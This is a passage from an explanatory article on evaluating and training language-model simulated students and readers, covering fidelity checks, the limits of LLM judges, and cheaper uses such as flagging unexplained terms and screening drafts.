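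Yang and colleagues also used the pooled chess simulator to train a tutor, which earned rewards when the simulated player chose a better move after its advice. Competitive players found 90.5% of this tutor's responses free of misleading errors, compared with 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the simulated player. But the StudentSim reward also included checks on teaching style and on whether the tutor described the board correctly, which may explain much of the difference. The study did not measure whether anyone's chess improved.

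Do and colleagues trained small models to be selective, using examples of pupils who changed their answer only after targeted feedback. This raised one model's selective flip score by 0.56 on arithmetic problems and by 0.25 on a set with more finely divided misconceptions. GPT-4o mini wrote the examples, so the trained models imitate the researchers' idea of a consistent pupil, and nobody has shown that real pupils behave that way.

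### Checks to pass before grading

These failures suggest five checks a simulated reader should pass before a developer relies on its gains. The examples use a simulated child who knows what a cell is but not that water presses on the bacterial wall.

| Check | Example | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading, it matches real readers on each question | It can define a cell but can't say why a damaged wall makes one burst | Near-perfect scores from a model told to be a child |
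| Irrelevant text doesn't improve its answers | Padding leaves the bursting unexplained | Improvement after any feedback |
| Relevant text improves only the answers it supports | The pressure sentence explains the bursting, but not how other antibiotics jam the cell's machinery | Use of the model's own knowledge once the topic comes up |
| The profile survives rewording and conversation | It gives the same answers after several follow-up questions | Leakage that a single question misses |
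| It ranks new explanations as real readers' gains do | It and a group of children both learn more from the same version | A correct average made up of the wrong answers |

The last check requires people, and the first requires answers from people. A developer would also have to repeat the checks for each kind of reader and each subject, because a simulator that imitates pupils' subtraction errors may still answer questions about bacteria much better than the pupils could.

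Another model is a poor substitute for people in judging whether simulated students follow their profiles. In *Exploring LLM-based Student Simulation for Metacognitive Cultivation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a model score how consistently simulated students with learning difficulties did so. None of the five students with the model's highest initial scores was among the five that human experts ranked highest. In one case, the model accepted a student's fluent explanations for contradictions in its profile, while an expert objected that the student seemed much keener on learning than the profile allowed.

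Comparisons of simulated readers with people should measure both ranking and absolute error, because a simulator, like a person judging what others know, can do well on one and badly on the other. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) uses both measures to compare six models' ratings of feedback with real learners' ratings.

### Uses that need less fidelity

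Some tasks, such as flagging undefined terms, don't require a model to set aside its own knowledge. The model can list the technical words in an answer, find where the answer explains each one, and compare the unexplained words with a list of words the audience knows. A model that can define "peptidoglycan" can still do this, because it only has to check whether the answer contains a definition.

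*JRE-L* (2025) describes a system for writing science journalism that also uses a model as a simulated reader. Asking a model to rate an article's readability had given poor results, so the developers had a smaller model take notes on the article and explain its key terms. The notes were better when the article explained the terms in plain language. But the instructions let the model supply its own explanation when the article had none, which can hide the omission. A tool for finding missing explanations should require the model to report "not explained" instead.

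Even older models were fairly good at checking whether one text contains information from another. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 Turbo checked whether points from an explanation appeared in other texts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with individual human annotators on news summaries ranged from 0.48 to 0.71, while the annotators' agreement with each other ranged from 0.35 to 0.71.

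A search for technical words would not flag "The drug damages the wall, so the cell bursts", because no word in the sentence refers to the missing step. A developer could instead ask the model to list every fact that the conclusion depends on, and then check which ones the answer states. This uses the model's expertise. The model may also list obvious facts, but a writer can dismiss those in seconds.

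Simulated readers could also narrow down a large set of drafts before people test the rest. At 93 readers per version and $2 per reading, as in the earlier estimate, testing 20 drafts would cost $3,720, while testing only the simulator's top two would cost $372. The simulator would have to rank a good draft in its top two more often than a random choice would, but it would not have to predict any reader's gain accurately.
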